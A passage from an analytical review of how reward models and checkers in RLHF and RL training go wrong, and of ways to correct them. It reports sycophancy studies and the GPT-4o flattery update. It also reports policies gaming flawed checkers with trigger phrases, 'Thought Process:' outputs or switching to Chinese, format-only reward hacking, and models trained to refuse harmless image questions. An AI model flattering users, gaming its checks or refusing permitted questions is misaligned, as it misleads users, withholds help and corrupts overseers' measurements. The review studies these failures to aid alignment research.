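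Ibarz and colleagues tried to separate these preferences from accidental mistakes. They estimated that the evaluators mislabelled 5% to 10% of the clips, then added mistakes at various rates to the program's labels. Mistakes at the human rate made little difference in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Few pairs in that game contain any points, so each mistake matters more. Mistakes explain much less in Pong and Breakout, which suggests that the evaluators' consistent preferences were the main cause there. However, the evidence on the human-trained reward models is limited to one run per game.

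Some imprecision in the human labels was harmless. In Q\*bert, the evaluators did not distinguish clips in which the agent covered one tile from clips in which it covered two, but the reward learned from their labels still matched the score well over 1,000 steps.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by confirming a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are now old, but the researchers also looked for the cause in the labels.

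"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model then used these features to predict which answer the human labeler preferred. It was right 71.3% of the time on held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

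Evaluators were somewhat more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs when the other features were held constant. Matching those beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Evaluators also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with users is often appropriate because users are often right. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). Their measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The table gives this difference in percentage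 points for three sets of human preferences.

| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, both answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often arises where agreement is right. That fairly summarizes the first two rows, but the largest value in the table is +23.4, for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena. A developer who trained on those votes would reward agreement most strongly where the user needed correcting.

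Reward misidentification can occur even when every label is correct. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, labels that correctly favour agreement fit the rule "agree with the user" as well as they fit "agree when the user is right". A reward model that learns to favour any agreement with the user will predict most of the labels well but fail when the user is wrong.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

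A weak preference in the labels can become a strong one in the policy. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. If nothing else distinguished the answers, the Bradley-Terry model would give the agreeable answer a reward about 0.35 higher. With β at 0.1, the best policy would then multiply the odds of that answer by about 35, by the same arithmetic as in the goblin example. Real answers differ in many other ways, so the actual effect could be much smaller.

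Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts that contain a false belief and pair each answer that endorses the belief with each answer that corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that evaluators prefer the endorsement. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward favours endorsement on average exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive. Under weak optimisation, the policy endorses false beliefs more often if this average is positive and less often if it is negative.

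Counting how often evaluators prefer endorsement therefore doesn't show whether endorsement earns a higher reward on average. Suppose nine of ten endorsing answers each beat a correction in 60% of comparisons, and the tenth recommends something so dangerous that it wins only one in 1,000. The log-odds of winning are 0.41 for each of the nine and −6.91 for the tenth, which gives an average of −0.33 over all ten. Correction earns the higher reward on average, even though evaluators usually prefer nine of the ten endorsing answers.

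Stronger optimisation can reverse this effect. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers endorse the belief. Training with β at 10 lowers that share slightly, to 49.7%, but training with β at 1 raises it to 57%. At β = 1 the policy has almost stopped giving the dangerous answer, so that answer's low score no longer limits the other nine. A developer who tested for sycophancy early in training could therefore see an improvement that later reversed.

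The researchers measured the reward gap in public reward models. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to endorse the user's false belief and 64 with instructions to correct it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then used best-of-n sampling to test whether the gap predicted behaviour. Sycophancy rose as *n* grew on prompts where the endorsing answers scored higher, and fell on the other prompts.

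These results support the step from reward to policy more directly than the step from labels to reward, because Shapira and colleagues did not train reward models on labels with different amounts of bias. The gaps in public reward models might come partly from the language models they were built from, which can influence a reward model's values even when the labels are identical.

When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they gave the same reward model a version of the conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, best-of-n sampling selected more truthful answers. The reward model could evidently distinguish many true answers from false ones, but gave truth too little weight without that request.

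### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give answers.

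The relative weight of two rewards can decide which answer is best. Suppose the main reward puts an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the reward from users' ratings puts it 2 points below. If the second reward has a weight of *w* and the first a weight of 1 − *w*, the honest answer's advantage is

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

The honest answer ranks higher when *w* is below one third. Raising *w* from 0.3 to 0.4 changes which answer is best, although neither reward changes.

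OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But someone who believes an undeserved compliment has no reason to press thumbs-down. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and their ratings, preferences between answers and use of the product looked good. But if users reward flattery, a test based on their approval will favour a flattering model, just as biased held-out labels favour a biased reward model. OpenAI's broader tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and later called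 this the wrong decision.

The account is good evidence that a company can miss a systematic error when its training signal and its tests share the same bias, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal was the main cause. This is because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

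Memory of a user can increase a model's inappropriate agreement without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised such agreement by 7 percentage points. Better labels would not necessarily remove this effect.

### Whose judgement the reward reflects

The three preference datasets in the table above came from different people doing different tasks. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers were asked to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena's votes came from members of the public comparing models. Community Alignment used annotators from five countries because it was designed to study differences in values. The datasets also differed in how the stakes of the user's claim affected the preference for agreement. From low to high stakes, it grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points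 in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

These differences mean that "human preference" varies between groups of evaluators. They do not show which group is right, or whether the people or the instructions caused them, because the datasets also contain different questions and answers.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who label answers to their own prompts may share a misconception in the prompt, and so prefer an answer that repeats it. Independent evaluators are less likely to share it. The high figure for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but testing it would require both kinds of evaluator to judge the same answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes another possible source of systematic bias, the rater's own state while labelling.

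A single reward model also has to combine the judgements of people who disagree. Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If everyone compares every pair and always follows this ranking, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against the first rival | Wins against the second rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B | 60% against C | 60% |
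| B | 40% against A | 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A | 0% against B | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but the reward model ranks B first, with fitted rewards of about 1.5 for B, 1.2 for A and 0 for C. It predicts that 58% of evaluators would choose B over A, when only 40% do. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If evaluators compare all pairs equally often, a higher reward always means more predicted wins, so the rewards rank the answers by their average win rate. This is the Borda count from voting theory.

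B may well be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But its position depends on the data including C. If evaluators had compared only A and B, A would have the higher reward. Whoever chooses which answers evaluators compare can therefore change which one gets the highest reward, even if everyone's opinions stay the same.

The labels also don't record how much a choice matters to each person. Suppose A is 1 point better than B for 60% of users and 10 points worse for the other 40%, perhaps because it recommends a food they are allergic to. Serving A instead of B would change the average by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points. If everyone chooses the answer that is better for them, A still wins 60% of the comparisons and receives a reward about 0.4 higher than B's. The gap would be the same if every user were nearly indifferent and chose A 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model treats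 the split as a measure of how close the answers are, even when it comes from two groups with firm and opposite views.

Low accuracy is a poor measure of disagreement, because the reward model's own flaws may also lower it. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to predict the choices in HH-RLHF. None reached 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They attribute the difficulty partly to the subjectivity of the choices. But scores rose as high as 0.84 when they added four measurements computed from the same text: length, toxicity, whether the answer was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. The original models had evidently missed information in the text, so disagreement cannot explain the whole shortfall.

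Developers who use AI judges still have to choose whose values to apply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with suppressing them. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, so the problem comes more from particular instructions than from AI judges in general.

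Adding more AI judges may also help less than it seems. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 98% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports a measurement of nine leading AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes.

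### When a program checks the answer

Programs can check answers in maths and programming, but these checkers also make errors. They can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Rules that compare answers tend to produce false negatives, because the same answer can be written in different ways. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four common checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the solution.

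Software tests more often produce false positives, because they check only a limited number of cases. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, an attacker found patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. When language models wrote new tests to cover the missing cases, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

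The reference solution can also be wrong. This affects about 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a well-known programming benchmark.

If errors are random, one number describes how much information survives. Let FP be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and FN the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − FN and a wrong one earns FP, so the difference is

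J = 1 − FP − FN

Many training programs generate a group of answers to each prompt and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. The policy then learns from the difference between correct and wrong answers, multiplied by J. Learning slows as J falls, stops when J is 0 and reverses when J is negative. The table lists J, calculated from error rates in the synthesis.

| Checker | False positives | False negatives | J |
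|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath reward model, on a different test | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Policies can improve despite a lot of random error in their rewards. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without the errors. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, even though J was higher, at 0.4. The formula gives the direction of learning under simplified conditions, but it does not guarantee that a particular model will train successfully.

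### Errors that a policy can exploit

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Egashira and colleagues deliberately built flaws into a checker in a set of arithmetic experiments. When a flaw involving the word "python" let wrong answers pass, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained with a correct checker. With a flaw triggered by opening a response with "Certainly", accuracy plateaued at 64.3%. When a flaw worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

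The drop in accuracy depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start, multiplied by how much extra reward the trigger earned. The same flaw may therefore ruin a policy that starts with a habit of using the trigger but have no effect on another. An error rate measured on a fixed set of answers includes neither quantity.

The same thing happens with checkers that nobody has sabotaged. Some language-model judges accept answers consisting only of a phrase that usually introduces reasoning. In one training run with such a judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". Policies can also adapt to false negatives. One learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

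Some systematic errors do moderate harm because the policy cannot trigger them. A wrong answer key for one question, for example, doesn't give the policy a phrase that earns a reward on other questions. When researchers replaced correct solutions with the model's own wrong answers, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the solutions replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. Papers that call imperfect checkers good enough mostly tested random reversals, while papers that call noisy data destructive tested wrong answers that the model was already likely to give, which explains the apparent conflict between them.

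A checker can also get worse as the policy improves. One language-model judge without reference solutions rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. That measurement did not involve reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about training. The evidence from training is limited too, because 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy use a Qwen model.

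### Random rewards that raised test scores

The reliance on Qwen matters because some Qwen models improve even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so J is 0 and the simple theory predicts no learning.

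Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse. The Qwen model's gain largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gains from incorrect rewards. The first is that clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of an answer, may have strengthened a habit the model already had, such as reasoning in the style of program code. The second is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, a Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark of problems it had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third is that the strength of the starting model matters more than clipping, whose effect supporters of this view consider too small to explain the gains.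 They cite gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

The dispute is unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The evidence of memorisation is strong for this model and this benchmark, but memorisation would not explain gains in other models on unfamiliar problems. Under all three explanations, a higher test score after training does not prove that the labels were right. Training a second copy of the model with random rewards would show how much of the improvement occurs without information from the labels.

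### Rewards for the form of an answer

A checker can apply its rule perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models from the Qwen3-VL family, which read images and text, to answer questions about charts. One reward depended only on the format of the answer. During training, that reward rose by a factor of 4.7, while accuracy rose by a factor of only 1.1. Rewards that also checked the answer improved accuracy more than four times as much per unit of reward gained.

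A second experiment shows how a crude score can push a policy towards the wrong decision. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward looked mainly at whether the model had refused:

| Type of question | Score for refusing | Score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The program had access to each question's type, but the model had to infer it. If a question is either harmless or risky, refusing earns more on average when the chance that it is risky exceeds one third. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore refuse many questions that are probably harmless. For ambiguous questions, refusing always earns more.

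A larger model from the same family judged whether the trained models were exploiting the reward, for example by refusing unnecessarily. It found exploitation in 42.6% of the smallest model's answers and 18.3% of the largest model's, even when the test contained no ambiguous questions. The share was higher still among answers whose reward had risen during training, so these were not just old faults that training had failed to fix.

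Comparing answers with the words of a reference solution reduced the problem to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest. Adding points for mentioning objects in the image made it slightly worse at every size, because a model could name the objects without using them in its reasoning. On the chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced this word check with a language model that was shown the image, and exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They take this as evidence that whether extra information helps depends on how reliable the check is. The explanation is plausible, but the two checks were tested on different tasks, and the study used the same model to judge the chart models in training and to evaluate them. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect what that model tends to score highly.

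## Ways to correct a reward model, and how far they work

Engineers can intervene when they choose which behaviour to label, when they build the reward model, or when they train a policy on it. They can improve the labels by inventing trajectories for users to judge, as ReQueST does, or by collecting fresh labels during training. A cheaper option is to choose more carefully which answers evaluators compare.

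### Choosing which answers to compare

Developers often create comparisons for language models with best-of-N sampling. A model writes N answers to a prompt, an evaluator picks the best, and the dataset records that it beat either a random one of the others or the worst. The winning answers are better when N is larger, but Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that a larger N has a drawback as well as a benefit.

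The benefit is a larger margin between answers. In the simplest version of their theory, the best of N answers competes with one that the model wrote separately. Let F be the share of the model's answers that are no better than a given answer. If each individual answer is rare, the reward model that best fits unlimited data of this kind separates two answers by about

gap = (N − 1) × log(F of the better answer / F of the worse answer)

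When N is 2, the reward gap between answers at the 90th and 60th percentiles is 0.41, and the reward model predicts that the better answer wins 60% of the time. When N is 8, the gap grows to 2.84 and the predicted win rate to 94%. Small errors in estimating the rewards are less likely to reverse the larger gap.

The drawback is lower connectivity. Two answers from the bottom half are compared only if all N candidates come from that half, which happens 25% of the time when N is 2 and 0.4% of the time when N is 8. With a large N, nearly every comparison includes an excellent answer, so the data contain little evidence about which of two mediocre answers is better. The HalfCheetah experiments suggest that training a policy from scratch requires this kind of evidence.

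On artificial data, a larger N gave more accurate reward models when comparisons were scarce. With 8,192 or more comparisons, an N of 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than an N of 8. With real prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 comparisons with an N of 16 worked as well as 8,192 with an N of 2, and the smaller N never outperformed the larger one.

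Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. But they count choosing the best of N answers as a single label. They say a knockout tournament needs at most log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 answers takes 15 pairwise judgements, so the 2,048 best-of-16 comparisons would require about 31,000 judgements, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary pairwise ones. The advice makes more sense for images, where a person may be able to pick the best of 16 at a glance.

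They also recommend matching the source of the answers to the task. The gap between two answers grows with the share of generated answers that fall between them in quality. To separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, developers should therefore generate many mediocre answers. In a test on safety data, adding low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. Adding high-scoring answers also reduced accuracy on school maths problems, where the important distinction was between correct solutions and plausible mistakes. All these tests measured accuracy on fixed pairs, and the effect on a trained policy is still unknown.

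### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use optimisation to find comparisons worth labelling. They train five preference models, each of which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts which answer people would prefer. Two language models then play a game. The first writes an answer, and the second is given this answer and tries to write a rival that makes the five preference models disagree. The first learns to write answers that keep the disagreement low.

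The game uses disagreement among the five models as a substitute for error, because nobody labels the answers while it runs. On held-out comparisons, their average prediction was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of cases where they disagreed least and 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a less encouraging result from Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that choosing comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

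After training, 9.6% of the comparisons from the game both exceeded a fixed level of disagreement and revealed an error, compared with 4.4% for the untrained language models. Training therefore produced more errors per comparison generated, but fewer per label. About 30% of the trained models' high-disagreement comparisons revealed an error, compared with roughly 44% of the untrained models'. Even random comparisons from the untrained models revealed an error 34% of the time. The game would therefore require less generated text to find each error but more labels, which usually cost more. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on the errors, so it is unknown whether correcting them would help. Another language model supplied the "true" preferences.

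### Combining several reward models

In 2023 and 2024, Coste, Eisenstein, Ramé and their colleagues published influential studies of reward-model ensembles and a related method, weight averaging. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes four versions:

- Use the average score.
- Use the lowest score.
- Use the average score minus a penalty, which is a constant λ times the variance of the scores.
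- Average the weights of several networks to make a single reward model, a method called WARM.

Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2, but the lower minimum, 1. Its scores have a variance of 4, so with λ at 0.5 its penalised score is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, while the second answer's stays at 1.5. The minimum and the penalty are both forms of *pessimism*, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) defines as assigning a lower effective reward where the reward model is uncertain. Pessimism protects against an answer that one reward model wrongly scores highly, but it also holds back a good answer that only one model scores highly.

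The early studies found that ensembles often reduce overoptimisation but do not eliminate it. According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles help more when their reward models already differ before learning from preferences than when differences are introduced only at that stage. Even then, all the members shared some faults that policies could exploit. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a design that needs less compute, in which the reward models share one network and differ only in their last layer. It cites a comparison in which ensembles resisted hacking better when their members also had separate adjustments inside the network.

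A formula explains why shared errors limit the benefit. Suppose each of J reward models has errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

With σ² at 1 and five independent models, the variance falls to 0.2. If the correlation is 0.5, it falls only to 0.6, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5. Afrin and Shihab also prove a limit on how much, on average, the score of the highest-scoring of K answers can overstate its quality. For 1,000 answers, this limit is 3.7 with one model, 2.9 with five half-correlated models and 1.7 with five independent ones. The calculation assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve.

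Disagreement among the models in an ensemble cannot reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates flattery by 1 point, their scores are the same as they would be if flattery really were worth 1 point more. Distinguishing these possibilities requires evidence from outside the ensemble. One outside judge may not be enough, because its own random errors would look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges with independent errors, such as an exact program and a separate language model, can solve this problem.

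*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM, InfoRM and RRM, three reward model designs meant to resist reward hacking. All three gave higher scores to answers with a certain bias, and the bias spread during reinforcement learning with each of them, much faster with WARM than with the other two. WARM averages networks that start from the same model, so these networks are more likely to share a preference than the separate networks in the two-room grid, where averaging worked better.

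### Editing the last layer

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) corrects a reward model without retraining it. The team first built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs that each contain a good answer and a faulty one. For 784 of the pairs, two New York attorneys drafted or revised questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to include one fault, such as a fake authority, a missing step of reasoning or a dropped caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing general benchmark.

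Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs. Some did far worse on particular faults. When the fault was missing caveats, a 3-billion-parameter model based on Llama scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time.

The correction changes the weights in the last layer. Suppose an answer's representation has only two numbers, for accuracy and confidence, with weights of 1 and 2. An accurate, cautious answer (1, 0) scores 1, and an inaccurate, confident one (0, 1) scores 2. HARVE works as follows:

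1. Collect pairs for which the reward model prefers the faulty answer.
2. Subtract the good answer's representation from the faulty one's and average the differences. Here the result is (−1, 1).
3. Find the part of the weights that points in this direction, which is (−0.5, 0.5).
4. Subtract that part, multiplied by an adjustable strength, from the weights.

With a strength of 1, the weights become 1.5 and 1.5, so the two answers tie. The good answer wins only if the strength is above 1. At 1.25, for example, the weights are 1.625 and 1.375. This may explain why the best strength for all eight reward models was between 1.1 and 2.5. Along the edited direction, the new reward model rewards the opposite of what the old one did. A policy might exploit this too, for instance by adding needless caveats.

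For each reward model, Liu and colleagues used HARVE to edit out the three or four professional fault types on which it did worst. On test pairs of these types, the models scored the good answer higher 86% of the time on average, up from 62%, based on the published scores for each model. The paper's summary gives a slightly smaller gain of 21.1 points. Conventional fine-tuning that included the same example pairs reached 70%. On the other fault types, five reward models improved and three got slightly worse, although the paper's text reports improvement for all eight.

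The directions represent more than length or polish. Removing them in full raised the average by 16.7 points in one test, while removing only a general style direction did not improve it. However, GPT-5-mini wrote all the faulty answers in the professional pairs, both for editing and for testing, so the directions may partly capture how it rewrites answers. Seven of the eight reward models also improved on a separate benchmark, RM-Bench, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. HARVE needs examples of each fault, so it cannot correct undiscovered faults. Liu and colleagues also did not train a policy on the edited rewards.

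### Carrying a reward to new objects

GIFT, a method by Amin and colleagues, leaves the learned reward unchanged and translates new situations into familiar ones. Suppose a robot has seen people pack a paintbrush for an art class, and later finds modelling clay and a toothbrush. The toothbrush resembles a paintbrush in shape and name, but a person packing for the class would want the clay.

GIFT uses a language model to infer what intention explains the difference between trajectories that people preferred and ordinary ones from the same scenes, based on descriptions of both. The language model then uses this intention to decide which objects are relevant in a new scene. For example, if the intention is "pack art supplies", the robot scores clay as though it were a paintbrush and treats a toothbrush as irrelevant.

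Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, measuring how often the reward picked the trajectory a person would prefer. They compared GIFT with methods that matched objects by appearance, by name, or with a language model given no stated intention. GIFT did 20% better than the next best method on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and 7% better on moving a mug and sweeping up a spill. In a smaller test with a physical robot arm, GIFT also favoured packing the clay and storing a valuable phone.

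The demonstrations still do not determine the intention. "Pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies" both fit a demonstration with a paintbrush, but only the first includes clay. GIFT relies on the language model's general knowledge to choose between them, which will sometimes be wrong, and it has no way to signal uncertainty. The experiments also gave it the names of the objects, which a robot in a home would have to work out from its cameras. GIFT must treat every new object as either a familiar one or irrelevant, so it has no suitable reward for an object that matters in a completely new way.

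### Scoring answers or comparing them

The usual *scalar* reward model gives each answer a number. A *general preference model* takes two answers together and predicts which one people will prefer, so it can represent a cycle in which they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Formenti and colleagues argue that this flexibility can make the model easier to exploit.

Formenti and colleagues consider K answers to one prompt, with *n* labels for every possible pair. The general model estimates each pair separately from its own *n* labels. The scalar model estimates each answer's reward from all K − 1 pairs that include it, so its random errors average out. They derive an upper bound on the largest error in any predicted preference. This bound is larger for the general model, by a factor that grows roughly as √K. With 100 answers and 100 labels per pair, the bound is about 0.25 for the general model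 and 0.04 for the scalar one, at 95% confidence. A policy that searches for the worst error could therefore find a larger one in the general model.

This argument is a reason for caution, but it does not show that general models fail more often, because it compares only upper bounds and no experiment accompanies it. It also assumes that the true preferences fit on a single scale, which favours the scalar model. When groups of people disagree, a scalar model can make errors that no amount of data removes. In practice, a general preference model is also a neural network that shares features between answers, so it does not learn each pair from scratch.

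### Penalties written during training

Engineers can also leave the reward model as it is and limit what a policy does with it. The KL penalty is the usual method, but as *PIRA* (2025) notes, such limits often prevent a policy from reaching its full potential. Baldo and colleagues instead penalise particular faults as they appear. Their method, Dynalize, works alongside a frozen reward model:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores. It looks for faults in the answers that scored above average for their prompt.
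2. It describes each fault as a rule that a judge can check in a single answer. At most one new rule joins the list at a time, and only if the fault appeared in answers to at least two prompts.
3. A smaller language model checks every new answer against the whole list.
4. The answer's reward is its reward-model score minus 0.5 for each rule it breaks. An answer that scores 1.4 but breaks two rules therefore receives 0.4.
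5. A rule leaves the list when none of the sampled answers break it any more.

Baldo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In counselling, the policy wrote the next reply to a patient, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' judgements. In creative writing, it wrote short stories, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences. Outside benchmarks measured quality on a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for writing. The "end" column is an average over steps 150 to 200.

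| Task and training signal | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at the end | Reward-model score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, quality fell while the predicted reward kept rising. With Dynalize, quality peaked higher and then fell only slightly. Its final scores were higher than the best scores without it, so stopping the ordinary training at its peak would not have done as well.

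Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Like the goblins in ChatGPT, these habits are faults only when repeated, and a language model can detect the repetition by reading 32 answers at once. The habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. In creative writing, the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

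Dynalize can correct a fault only after it has appeared. "Okay" spread as quickly with Dynalize as without it until a rule against the word was added to the list. Training on multi-turn conversations, in which the reward model could see the policy's earlier replies, did not prevent the hacking either.

About half of Dynalize's final advantage in counselling came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, natural and unrepetitive language. Dynalize ended at 3.66 on that criterion, and the reward model alone ended at 2.52. For clinical accuracy, the scores were 3.73 and 3.54. Dynalize seems to have been better at removing formulaic writing than at improving the clinical content.

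The results also rely heavily on model judges. GLM 5.2 wrote the rules, played the patients and graded the conversations. Dynalize led by 0.45 points under GLM 5.2, and by 0.46 and 0.64 when Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, respectively, graded the same conversations. Its advantage is therefore unlikely to come from one grader's biases, but language models can share biases, and the evaluation did not include clinicians or real patients. Only GLM 5.2 graded the stories.

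Some of the rules are debatable. One penalises a counsellor for putting a disclaimer, such as "tell me if this misses the mark", before an observation. A clinician might consider such a disclaimer good practice, and RewardHackBench counts removing appropriate caveats as a fault. In effect, a general language model is overriding a reward model trained on psychologists' judgements, and nobody has tested how often its corrections are right.

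Four of the five authors work at Sword Health, a digital health company, and three of them helped create the counselling benchmark. The company's counselling data and reward model are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the counselling experiment exactly. The writing experiment used a public reward model and public prompts.

### Retraining on the faults that Dynalize found

Dynalize produces a list of faults and many examples of each, which engineers would want for repairing a reward model. Baldo and colleagues used them to create about 15,000 new comparisons for counselling, in each of which the preferred answer broke no rules and the rejected answer broke at least one. They added the new comparisons to the original 30,000 or so training examples and trained a new reward model.

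Accuracy on the held-out test hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. The benchmark score of a policy trained on the new reward model alone again rose and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising. Dynalize found mostly different faults this time, and it outperformed training on the new reward model alone.

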